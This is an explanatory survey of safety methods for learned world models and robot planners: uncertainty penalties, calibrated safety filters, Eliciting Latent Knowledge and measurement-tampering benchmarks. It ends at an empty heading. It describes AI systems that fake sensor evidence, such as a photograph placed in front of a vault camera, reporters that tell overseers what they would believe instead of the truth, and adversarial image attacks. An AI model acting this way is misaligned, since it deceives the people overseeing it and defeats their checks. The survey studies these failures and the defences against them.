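Networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same error. Suppose, again, that people in the recordings touch the hob only when they know it is off. Five networks trained on those recordings may all confidently predict that touching it is safe. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the penalty is too. If they all use one encoder that leaves out the toddler's hand, adding more networks will not recover that information.

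The arithmetic of the 1,000 equal plans shows how much this matters. Let the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $B$ networks reduces the winner's excess to about

$$3.2\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}}$$

With five networks and independent errors, that is about 1.4 units. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2.5, and it would still be about 2.3 with infinitely many networks.

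Engineers call it a common-mode failure when components meant to back each other up fail at the same time. Wang and colleagues warn of this in systems whose predictor and evaluator share data and representations. Search makes it worse. The uncertainty penalty is itself an estimate, so a planner that compares enough plans will tend to find some for which the penalty is too small. Robot safety filters with calibrated margins and agents that plan for the worst plausible hypothesis both face this problem.

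Ha and Schmidhuber had already noted that Bayesian models, which represent their own uncertainty, help "to some extent" but don't fully solve the problem.

### Convincing videos and bad choices

A different approach is to ask how often the recordings contain the actions the planner is comparing. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, combine this with an estimate of the model's error to judge whether a video model is good enough for planning. They measure the quality of a planner $\pi$ by its regret, the value it loses by not choosing the best available action:

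$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu(x, a^*(x)) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the scene, $\mu(x,a)$ is the true average value of action $a$ in that scene, and $a^*(x)$ is the best action. The result is scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a simulated arm has to move its red tip to a target. One model generated a sharp video in which the tip reached the target, but the chosen action failed when the arm carried it out. After they applied their method, the video showed a blurred and ghostly arm, and the planner chose the best action. Training rewards a model for matching the recordings, which mostly show common actions, so it can generate a realistic video of a rare action and still get the outcome wrong. A visual quality score also covers the whole picture, while the choice of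 action depends on where the tip ends up.

Their test uses a weight that compares how often a planner would take an action with how often the people or programs in the recordings took it:

$$\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid x)}$$

Let $\hat{u}$ be the value the model predicts and $\hat\varepsilon$ its estimated error on recordings held back from training. For each fixed action $b$, the certificate is

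$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}_\pi(x) - \hat{u}(x,b)\right] - \hat\varepsilon\,\|\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\|$$

The first term is how much better the model predicts the planner will do than always taking $b$. The second is how far off that comparison could be. A model passes if $\text{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is now a small tolerance instead of a temperature.

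Suppose the kitchen robot plans to carry a glass around an obstacle, as people did in 90 per cent of the recordings, rather than slide it past, as they did in 0.5 per cent. The size of the weight difference is $\sqrt{1/0.9 + 1/0.005}$, or about 14. With an estimated error of 0.05, the comparison counts as settled only if the model predicts an advantage of about 0.7 or more for carrying the glass. If people had slid the glass in 10 per cent of the recordings, an advantage of about 0.17 would be enough.

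Kim and colleagues named their method CURE, for "Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore". It first tests three versions of the model. One has ordinary training, another gives more weight to rare actions, and a third concentrates on the actions the planner tends to choose. If none passes, CURE looks for actions with too few recordings. With $n$ recordings, $|B|$ possible actions and a cap of $M$ on the weights, the number missing for action $b$ is

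$$d(x,b) = n\left[\frac{1}{|B|M} - \hat\pi_{\text{rec}}(b \mid x)\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. CURE then collects new recordings in proportion to these gaps and retrains the model. Once one or more versions pass, it keeps the one with the largest margin. If the top actions in a scene are still too close to separate, it runs more rollouts and considers more candidates, but only where the recordings give enough support.

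The tests covered a kicked ball, a simulated arm, and a robot pushing blocks on a table, in simulation and on real video. In the simulated table task, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When Kim and colleagues picked the same share of decisions by PSNR, a standard measure of image accuracy, the selected decisions had a regret of 0.49 and the others 0.26. The standard model's videos were more realistic overall than CURE's, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

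More search helped only when the recordings covered the relevant actions. When 5 per cent of recordings departed from the default action, considering 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. At 0.5 per cent, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77, and new data helped much more than extra search. Adding 300 recordings chosen by CURE's rule reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38. This is further evidence against relying on a model's own uncertainty to find its errors, although spreading the new recordings evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE's rule.

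The next table gives average regret across four of the test settings. The columns show what share of the recordings departed from the default action. In the first column, all the methods except the standard model had the 300 new recordings.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| New recordings only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Penalty for uncertainty, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
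| Worst imagined rollout, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Cautious estimate from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

CURE did best in every column, but its lead over the ensemble was modest where data was scarcest. The two cautious rules that used one model did slightly worse than the standard planner with the same data, which is already somewhat cautious because it favours common actions. The certificate also worked on a much larger video generator, CogVideoX-2B, where certified decisions had a regret of 0.016 and uncertified decisions had a regret of 0.245.

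These are averages, and a planner can have low average regret while occasionally causing a disaster. The certificate for a whole model also guarantees only that no single action, repeated in every scene, would beat the planner by more than the tolerance. It assumes that the effects of actions can be inferred from the recordings, which isn't true of the hob recordings. When data is missing, CURE carries out the rare action and records what happens. That is reasonable for pushing blocks, but a robot shouldn't turn the unmarked valve to find out which way the gas flows.

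### Searching for failures on purpose

Even an accurate model can mislead a planner that samples too few of its predictions. If a spill has a 3 per cent chance in each rollout, ten rollouts will miss it about 74 per cent of the time. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for such outcomes deliberately. Their video models start from random noise $\epsilon$, which determines which of the possible futures the model generates. They look for the action that does least badly in its worst plausible future:

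$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_\epsilon C(f(\epsilon, h, a))$$

where $f$ generates the video from the history $h$, and $C$ is high if the video shows a particular failure, such as spilled coffee beans. A vision-language model judges whether the failure occurs, and a further term keeps the noise close to what the generator saw in training, so that the video remains plausible. This raised the share of dangerous outcomes detected from 54 to 94 per cent, and the success rate of a robot policy from 39 to 71 per cent. It can find only failures that the model considers possible, though, so it wouldn't have helped much with a VizDoom model that had stopped producing fireballs.

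An attacker can use the same kind of search to cause failures. Small changes to a camera image, too slight for a person to notice, can make the encoder produce a misleading latent state. Because a world model carries its state forward, one altered frame might affect a whole rollout. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, tested this by altering the first input to a small recurrent network and comparing the later error in its state with that of a network without memory:

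$$A_k = \frac{E_k^{\text{recurrent}}}{E_k^{\text{memoryless}}}$$

After one step, this ratio was 2.26 in a deterministic network and 0.65 in a stochastic one that imitated Dreamer's RSSM. Each ratio compares two networks at the same step, so it doesn't measure how much the alteration grew or shrank over time. The memoryless network in the comparison received a fresh alteration at every step.

The test is also too small to establish a practical threat. The deterministic network was untrained, with 32 inputs and random weights. Its ratio fell to 1.01 by the second step and 0.02 by the fifth, so the attack wasn't persistent by Parmar's definition, which requires the ratio to stay well above 1 after the first step. The predicted reward over 30 steps changed by less than 0.2 per cent. Training the network on altered inputs reduced the first ratio from 2.26 to 0.92.

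Parmar also tried a trained DreamerV3 model, but it was a debugging version with synthetic images. The ratio was about 0.03, and the agent's actions changed very slightly. Work on driving models that Parmar surveys provides stronger evidence. In that work, altering the inputs that describe physical conditions increased planning errors by about 20 per cent, while the predicted scenes still looked realistic.

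## Robot safety filters that check plans inside a learned model

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action before a robot carries it out. If it predicts that the action would lead to a state from which the robot could no longer avoid a failure, it substitutes a safer action. The filter works without changes to the planner, even a faulty one, so engineers can use the same filter with a planner, an imitation policy, or a person operating the robot by remote control.

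The filters in this section make predictions with a learned world model, so the errors that mislead planners can also mislead the filters. Much of the research on these filters is about how to allow for those errors.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles by its closed end. If the arm pulls the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it slows down while they are all still in the bag. A filter that reacted only to visible spills would act too late to prevent them.

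Control theorists find such points of no return with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. An engineer first writes a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative if the state $s$ is a failure and positive if it isn't. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$, the safety value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts from $s$ and does its best to stay safe. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, even when $\ell(s)$ is still positive.

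Suppose the kitchen robot is rolling towards a toddler who is sitting still. It covers 30 cm per time step and can slow down by 10 cm per step. Coming within 10 cm of her counts as a failure, so $\ell$ is the distance in centimetres minus 10. At a distance of 50 cm, full braking takes the robot to 30 cm and then 20 cm, where it stops. The smallest margin is 10, so the state is safe. At 30 cm the current margin is 20, which looks fine, but even full braking takes the robot to 10 cm and then into the toddler, so the value is −10.

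The filter applies the recursion one step ahead. If $a^{\text{task}}$ is the action the planner proposes, the robot executes

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(f(s,a^{\text{task}})) > \epsilon \\ \arg\max_a V(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. If the robot is 50 cm from the toddler and the planner wants to keep its speed, the next state would be 20 cm away at full speed. That state has a negative value, so the filter brakes instead.

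A planner adds up scores, so a large reward later can make up for a bad moment. The minimum in the recursion prevents this by making the value of a path equal to the score at its worst moment.

### Running the recursion on camera images

The traditional method requires someone to write down the state, its dynamics and the margin function. For a car, the state can be a position and a heading, and a computer can calculate $V$ on a grid of all the possibilities. Nobody can do this for a soft bag full of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace the state with a world model's latent state $z$ and the dynamics with the model's predictions. The margin function becomes a classifier trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, much like a learned guardrail. The recursion becomes

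$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which makes the calculation converge. A network learns $V$ from rollouts, so training the filter causes no accidents beyond those already in the world model's training data.

They first tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because the exact answer is known for that problem. The filter used camera images and the car's heading. It prevented a collision from 240 of 250 starting positions where one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a filter trained with the true state and dynamics. In another version, the world model was trained only on recordings of the car driving straight or turning left. The filter then treated a collision as unavoidable if the car needed to turn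 right to escape, so gaps in the recorded actions made it too cautious.

The next task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a simple rule against contact wouldn't have worked. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fall until step 28, when they were down. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the rate of red blocks falling from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. A competing method that estimated the risk of failure did slightly worse at one threshold and left 70 per cent of trials unfinished at a stricter one.

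For the real bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations in which the sweets spilled, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained an imitation policy on demonstrations with the bag's opening sealed, so that it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one Skittle fell out. The filter also didn't interfere with a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

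The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or put a black cloth under it, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had learned the motion of only one kind of bag. This may be a more dangerous error than failing to recognize the bag, because the encoding would not look unusual.

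### Counting the unfamiliar as failure

A filter that relies on a world model can approve an unsafe action if the model mispredicts the outcome. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden zone. When a rollout drove the car into the zone, the model's next frames showed it in a safe place elsewhere. The value function learned from such rollouts that driving into the zone was harmless.

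Their remedy, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. It trains an ensemble of $K$ small networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a distribution $p_k$, and measures their disagreement as

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts that a nudged glass will fall three times in ten, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If some networks are sure that it will fall and others are sure that it won't, $u$ is large. The formula therefore picks out epistemic uncertainty and ignores randomness that the networks agree about, which MOPO's penalty does not. The new margin function is

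$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\bar u - u)\right\}$$

where $\bar u$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Because this margin goes into the recursion, the filter steers away several steps before the robot reaches a situation the model can't predict. No reward can outweigh the uncertainty, as it can when uncertainty is only a penalty on the score.

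Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives percentages of 1,000 trials, and its last column gives the average share of actions the filter replaced.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe, counting both kinds of uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
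| UNISafe, counting only epistemic uncertainty | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

Treating randomness as danger prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often didn't finish the task. Even the better version of UNISafe failed in a fifth of trials.

They also built a filter for a real arm playing Jenga, and replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the earlier kind of filter, but in 8 per cent with UNISafe. If even the safest available action leads somewhere the model can't predict, UNISafe can stop the robot and wait for a person. Stopping is sensible with a Jenga tower, but it can be dangerous in a kitchen, for example while the robot is tilting a pan of hot oil.

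UNISafe helps most when the recordings contain few failures. In the car task, a comparison filter trained on 1,000 careful drives and no unsafe ones had a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent at telling safe states from unsafe ones, which is no better than chance. UNISafe reached 84 per cent with the same data. With 500 random drives, some of which ended in collisions, both reached 97 per cent.

In the kitchen, UNISafe would probably stop the robot from turning the unmarked valve if the networks' predictions of what would happen differed. But it would let the robot touch the hob if the networks had all learned from the same recordings that this is safe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar, and that the ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

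### Setting a margin from past errors

A safety filter needs a margin for error in the learned model. Conformal calibration, also called conformal prediction, sets this margin from the errors the model made on recordings it was not trained on.

Suppose engineers have 99 such runs of the kitchen robot. For each run, they record the model's largest error in predicting the robot's position, and they sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If they accept an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. In general, with $N$ runs and an error rate of $\alpha$, the margin is

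$$q = R_{(\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest error and the brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest error is 4 cm and the robot has to stay 30 cm away from the toddler, the filter accepts only plans with a predicted distance of at least 34 cm.

If the next run comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. This holds however bad the model is and however its errors are distributed, because a worse model gets a larger margin. With fewer than 19 runs, there is too little data to guarantee a 5 per cent error rate with a finite margin.

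The guarantee holds only on average over both the new run and the choice of calibration runs. With any one set of 99 calibration runs, the true coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points. More seriously, the guarantee does not hold separately for each kind of situation. If the toddler is in the kitchen during only 4 per cent of runs, the margin could be too small in every one of those runs and the guarantee would still hold.

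The filter's guarantee also depends on which errors the engineers calibrate. Seo and colleagues use conformal calibration to set UNISafe's threshold $\bar u$ from recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter will mistake a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it will mistake a dangerous movement for a familiar one, because there are no recordings of unknown dangers to calibrate on.

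A planner can easily break exchangeability, the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Someone else's choices produced the calibration runs, whereas the planner's search favours actions that the model overrates. If the planner compares 20 plans, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of an error larger than the margin, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one plan has such an error. The planner may well choose that plan. The problem is worse if the planner seeks out new situations, because the 99 old errors may have little to do with the errors it will meet there.

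One response is to keep recalibrating while the robot works. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses the difference to adjust the set of plausible errors, then takes the worst safety value within that set. This should help when the model gradually becomes less accurate, but the filter can only respond to errors after observing them, and the first large error may cause an accident.

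### SLS²: margins inside the planner

A filter that corrects a finished plan can leave the robot stuck. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead builds calibrated margins into the planner. Its system, SLS², learns a JEPA-style world model from camera images and plans in that model's latent space.

They calibrate the model's error in predicting the next latent state, measured as

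$$r = e^\top\, \Sigma(z,a)^{-1} e$$

where $e$ is the difference between the actual and predicted states, and $\Sigma$ is a network's estimate of how large errors usually are for that state and action. The same error therefore counts for more where the model is normally accurate. For a plan of $T$ steps with a total error rate of $\delta$, they allow each step an error rate of $\delta/T$. A ten-step plan with a total of 5 per cent allows 0.5 per cent per step, which takes at least 199 recorded transitions to calibrate.

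Errors build up over a plan, so the states the robot might really be in form a tube around the predicted path. SLS² plans the robot's corrections along with its path, which helps to keep the tube narrow. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state a score $c$, where higher is safer, and the planner requires

$$c(\hat z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

at every step $k$. The first allowance, $\eta$, is for the classifier's mistakes. Nath and colleagues calibrate it on images that break the rule, so that few of them would score above it. The second allowance, $\tau_k$, is for the width of the tube. The whole tube also has to stay within a calibrated region of latent space that the recordings cover, which should make it harder for the planner to exploit errors in unfamiliar places.

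SLS² was tested on three simulated tasks. One limited the angle of an arm's joint, another required a gripper to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and the third required two arms to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of trials that broke the rule, with 35 starting positions and goals per task.

| Method | Joint angle | Cube height | Rope and obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
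| Planner without the rule | 100 | 100 | 46 |
| Same planner with a latent safety filter | 0 | 100 | 63 |
| Planner with the rule but no tube | 0 | 69 | 31 |
| SLS² | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much the margins matter. They add very little computing time, but they make the planner less likely to reach its goal. SLS² moved the rope to its goal in 89 per cent of trials, while the planner that ignored the obstacle did so in every trial. The filter's poor results on the cube and the rope are harder to interpret, because they come from a version that Nath and colleagues trained themselves as a baseline.

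In the paper's theorem, "probabilistically safe" means that the true latent state will stay inside the tube for the whole plan with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee assumes that the errors made while the planner is in control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues try to make that plausible by calibrating on varied runs with random starting points and goals. The theorem also uses a linear approximation of how the robot departs from its plan, and assumes that the error sets used in planning contain those the robot meets. It does not cover the classifier, whose error rate is allowed for separately.

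None of the constrained tests used a real robot. Nath and colleagues had two real arms stretch a rope to match a picture, but they used the basic planner, without a rule or a tube.

### JEPA-Shield: checking in metres

Safety rules such as "stay off the kerb" apply to physical space, but an error in a latent state has no obvious size in centimetres. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) therefore translates a JEPA model's rollouts into physical movement before checking them. One added network converts the predicted latent states into the vehicle's future positions and headings. Another marks the unsafe parts of the current camera image, such as parked cars.

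They calibrate the entire predicted path at once. For each of 1,000 held-out runs, they calculate a single score

$$R = \max_{h,d}\; \frac{|x_{h,d} - \hat x_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

where $x_{h,d}$ is the true value of coordinate $d$ after $h$ steps, $\hat x_{h,d}$ is the prediction, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error of that kind in training. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin comes from the 951st smallest score. Because each score is the worst error of a whole run, the resulting tube covers every step together, and there is no need to divide the error rate between steps. This matters most for a tractor with a trailer. If the angle between them is slightly uncertain, the trailer could be in many more places, even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

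For each step of a plan, the shield also checks whether the vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards, with every position in the tube clear of obstacles. It keeps the plan up to the last step that passes and finishes with the braking manoeuvre. The planner samples many plans and averages the good ones. The shield checks the average as well as the samples, because averaging a safe plan that passes a pillar on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a plan that hits the pillar.

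The tests consisted of 288 simulated parking trials, split equally between a car, a tractor-trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. JEPA-Shield broke no safety rules, and it parked successfully in 84, 82 and 99 per cent of trials respectively. With no violations in 288 trials, the true violation rate for such tasks could still be about 1 per cent. A planner that used a learned estimate of clearance as a penalty broke the rules in 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 per cent of trials. Without its shield, JEPA-Shield broke the rules in 34.4 per cent of the tractor-trailer trials. When it kept the shield but lost the calibrated margin, it broke the rules in some of the tractor-trailer trials and some of the non-photorealistic car trials.

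The formal guarantee is much narrower than these impressive results suggest. It applies only to a single plan carried out without replanning, and only at intervals of 0.2 seconds, but JEPA-Shield makes a new plan after every interval. One tractor-trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and a 5 per cent error rate for each plan gives no useful limit on the chance of an error across all of them.

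The calibration runs also used recorded actions from experts and controllers, whereas the planner samples its own, more than 1,300 times per plan in the first car task. Kim and colleagues state that the coverage does not hold for all these candidates at once, and that exchangeability must be assumed separately for the plan the shield keeps. The calibration covers only the vehicle's motion. If the network that marks obstacles misses a child behind a parked car, the margin won't account for her. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still.

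### Examples of failure

All these methods need someone to specify what counts as failure, and most need labelled examples of it. SLS² used rendered images of simulated objects in forbidden positions. Producing similar examples of a toddler being hurt by a hob would require a very good simulator, because staging them in real life would endanger a child.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work the labels take. Working mostly in simulation, the researchers altered expert demonstrations so that robots pressed into the table, loosened their grip or moved a knife towards a person's hand. Recording the results gave them 25,434 labelled stretches of movement, 7,392 of them risky. They used these to train a risk detector that checks the predicted outcome of each planned movement. It reduced hazardous trials from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent on tasks from its training data. After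 the researchers added 258 examples that people had checked, it reduced staged hazards on a real arm from 43 to 6 out of 60.

Like LeCun's guardrails, these filters can't react to anything the encoder leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of using labels: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to help train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder. Either of the last two could restore a missing detail, such as the toddler's hand, but only if someone had thought to label it.

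The filters also depend on knowing the task in advance. Nakamura and colleagues note that adding a new rule means recomputing the value function, and their M&M's results show that even a similar object can require new recordings. Calibration is also specific to the task, so 1,000 parking runs provide no margin for pouring tea. A household robot would need labels and calibration runs for hundreds of chores, and more for each new chore its owners gave it.

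Treating uncertainty as failure guards against some unlabelled dangers, but only where the model's predictions are uncertain. If the model confidently and correctly predicts that closing the pantry door will shut the crying toddler inside, every filter described here would let the kitchen robot close it, unless someone has labelled a shut-in child as a failure.

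## The SmartVault problem: stating what is harmful in a model without labels

Someone can label a child getting shut in as a failure only if they have thought of that accident in advance. It would be much easier to ask the world model where the toddler is, since it may already use her position to predict that the crying will fade. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a model to answer such questions truthfully. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI safety.

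### A diamond and a camera

Their thought experiment is about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI operates it. A learned predictor takes the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether some of these predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The planner then searches for the actions with the best-looking result:

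$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; P_\theta(\text{the video looks good} \mid h_t, a)$$

Suppose locking every door keeps the diamond safe 95 per cent of the time, and the camera correctly shows whether it worked. Another plan puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The camera then shows a diamond 99 per cent of the time, whatever the thief does, so the planner chooses the photograph.

Perfect prediction doesn't help, because both predictions are already correct. It may make things worse, since a cruder model might not predict that the photograph would look convincing, and the planner would have no reason to choose it. The VizDoom agent differs mainly in that its plans stopped working outside its model.

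The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently clever plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They hope the missing information is already inside the predictor. To predict that the picture won't change when the thief lifts the diamond, the predictor must account for the photograph. The planner never uses that information, because its score depends only on the video.

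### Two reporters with the same training answers

The obvious way to get this information is to train an additional network, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. It reads the predictor's latent state $z$ and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers for simple situations, where they understand everything that happened. The reporter will hopefully also answer correctly in situations that people don't understand.

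At least two reporters fit the same training answers:

$$R_{\text{direct}}(z) = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(z) = B(\hat v(z), a)$$

The direct translator uses a function $T$ that converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, $T$ can search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead uses the predicted video $\hat v$ and the actions $a$ to infer what a person who saw them would believe ($B$).

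In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But in the photograph case, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because the owners would think so. A planner that relies on the human simulator can therefore fake the picture just as it could before.

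A person who watched the predicted video of the kitchen would see a clear floor and hear no crying, and might well conclude that the toddler was asleep upstairs. A human simulator would give that answer even if the latent state encoded that she was in the pantry.

Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If people answer 10 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, in a way a network can learn to predict, the human simulator matches all 1,000 answers and the direct translator matches only 990. More careful labelling removes this advantage, but the two then fit the training answers equally well.

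Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They count an answer $y$ about a hidden variable $Y$ as honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model $M^A$ and what it has observed, $o$:

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{M^A}(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y'$$

They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under the training objective in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either the honest agent or the simulator.

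The second theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't exclude methods that look inside the network or favour one kind of reporter for reasons other than its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be with an actual world model.

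### A penalty for complicated reporters

One proposed fix is to prefer simple reporters. The training loss gains a penalty for the reporter's complexity $K$:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \text{error}(R) + \lambda K(R)$$

The human simulator needs a model of everything people would use to interpret the video, whereas the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million parameters and the mapping takes 1 million. Their errors are equal, so training will favour the direct translator because it is smaller.

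Christiano and colleagues give a much larger predictor as a counterexample. The human simulator still needs 10 million parameters, because its complexity depends on how people think. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms or physical fields instead of solid objects, the dictionary has to specify how to find a diamond among them. Once the dictionary needs more than 10 million parameters, the same penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic, but point out that existing networks are complicated enough to make translation difficult anyway.

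ARC also considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this too. A reporter can use the latent state as a source of random numbers to choose between different stories that all fit the video. Its answers then vary a lot without revealing what happened.

ARC rejects a training method as soon as someone describes a plausible case in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a method that works for today's systems might fail with little warning for more capable ones. However, the standard doesn't show how often training would produce each kind of reporter, and estimating that requires experiments.

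### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experimental version of the vault. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. The paper introduces four text datasets with such tampering and tests whether a language model that can predict the measurements can also help detect it.

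In one dataset, the vault is a short Python program with a diamond object in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and then the program prints three measurements: the highest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the shine and description measurements so that they always give the result expected for a diamond. All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is still there.

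Each version of this dataset had 5,000 trusted training examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted examples, all three measurements wrongly indicated a diamond. The detectors had no labels identifying these examples.

The most successful method overall used signs of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody may have interfered with the first two. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the language model's internal activations to distinguish such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to the cases where all the measurements agreed. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen genuine success above a fake one. The table compares the results with simple baselines and with a classifier trained on the true answers, which serves as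 a ceiling.

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Three properties of the vault | Is the diamond there? | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI that has to make a profit | Three checks by an auditor | Is the money there? | The tampering classifier was best, but far from the ceiling |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Did the original text meet a condition? | The tampering classifier beat the baselines, but was not close to the ceiling |
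| Computer programs | Test results | Is the program correct? | No method came close to the ceiling |

These results show that a model trained to predict measurements can contain usable information about whether those measurements are genuine. But the researchers wrote the vault's tampering commands themselves, and they consider the vault dataset their least realistic. In the stories dataset, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the answers treated as true. The programs dataset is closest to a problem that engineers already have, and on it the new methods did worse than the simple baselines.

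The datasets were also fixed, so no planner was searching for ways past the detectors. A planner that compared enough fakes would probably find one that a detector missed, just as it can find errors larger than a safety filter's margin.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

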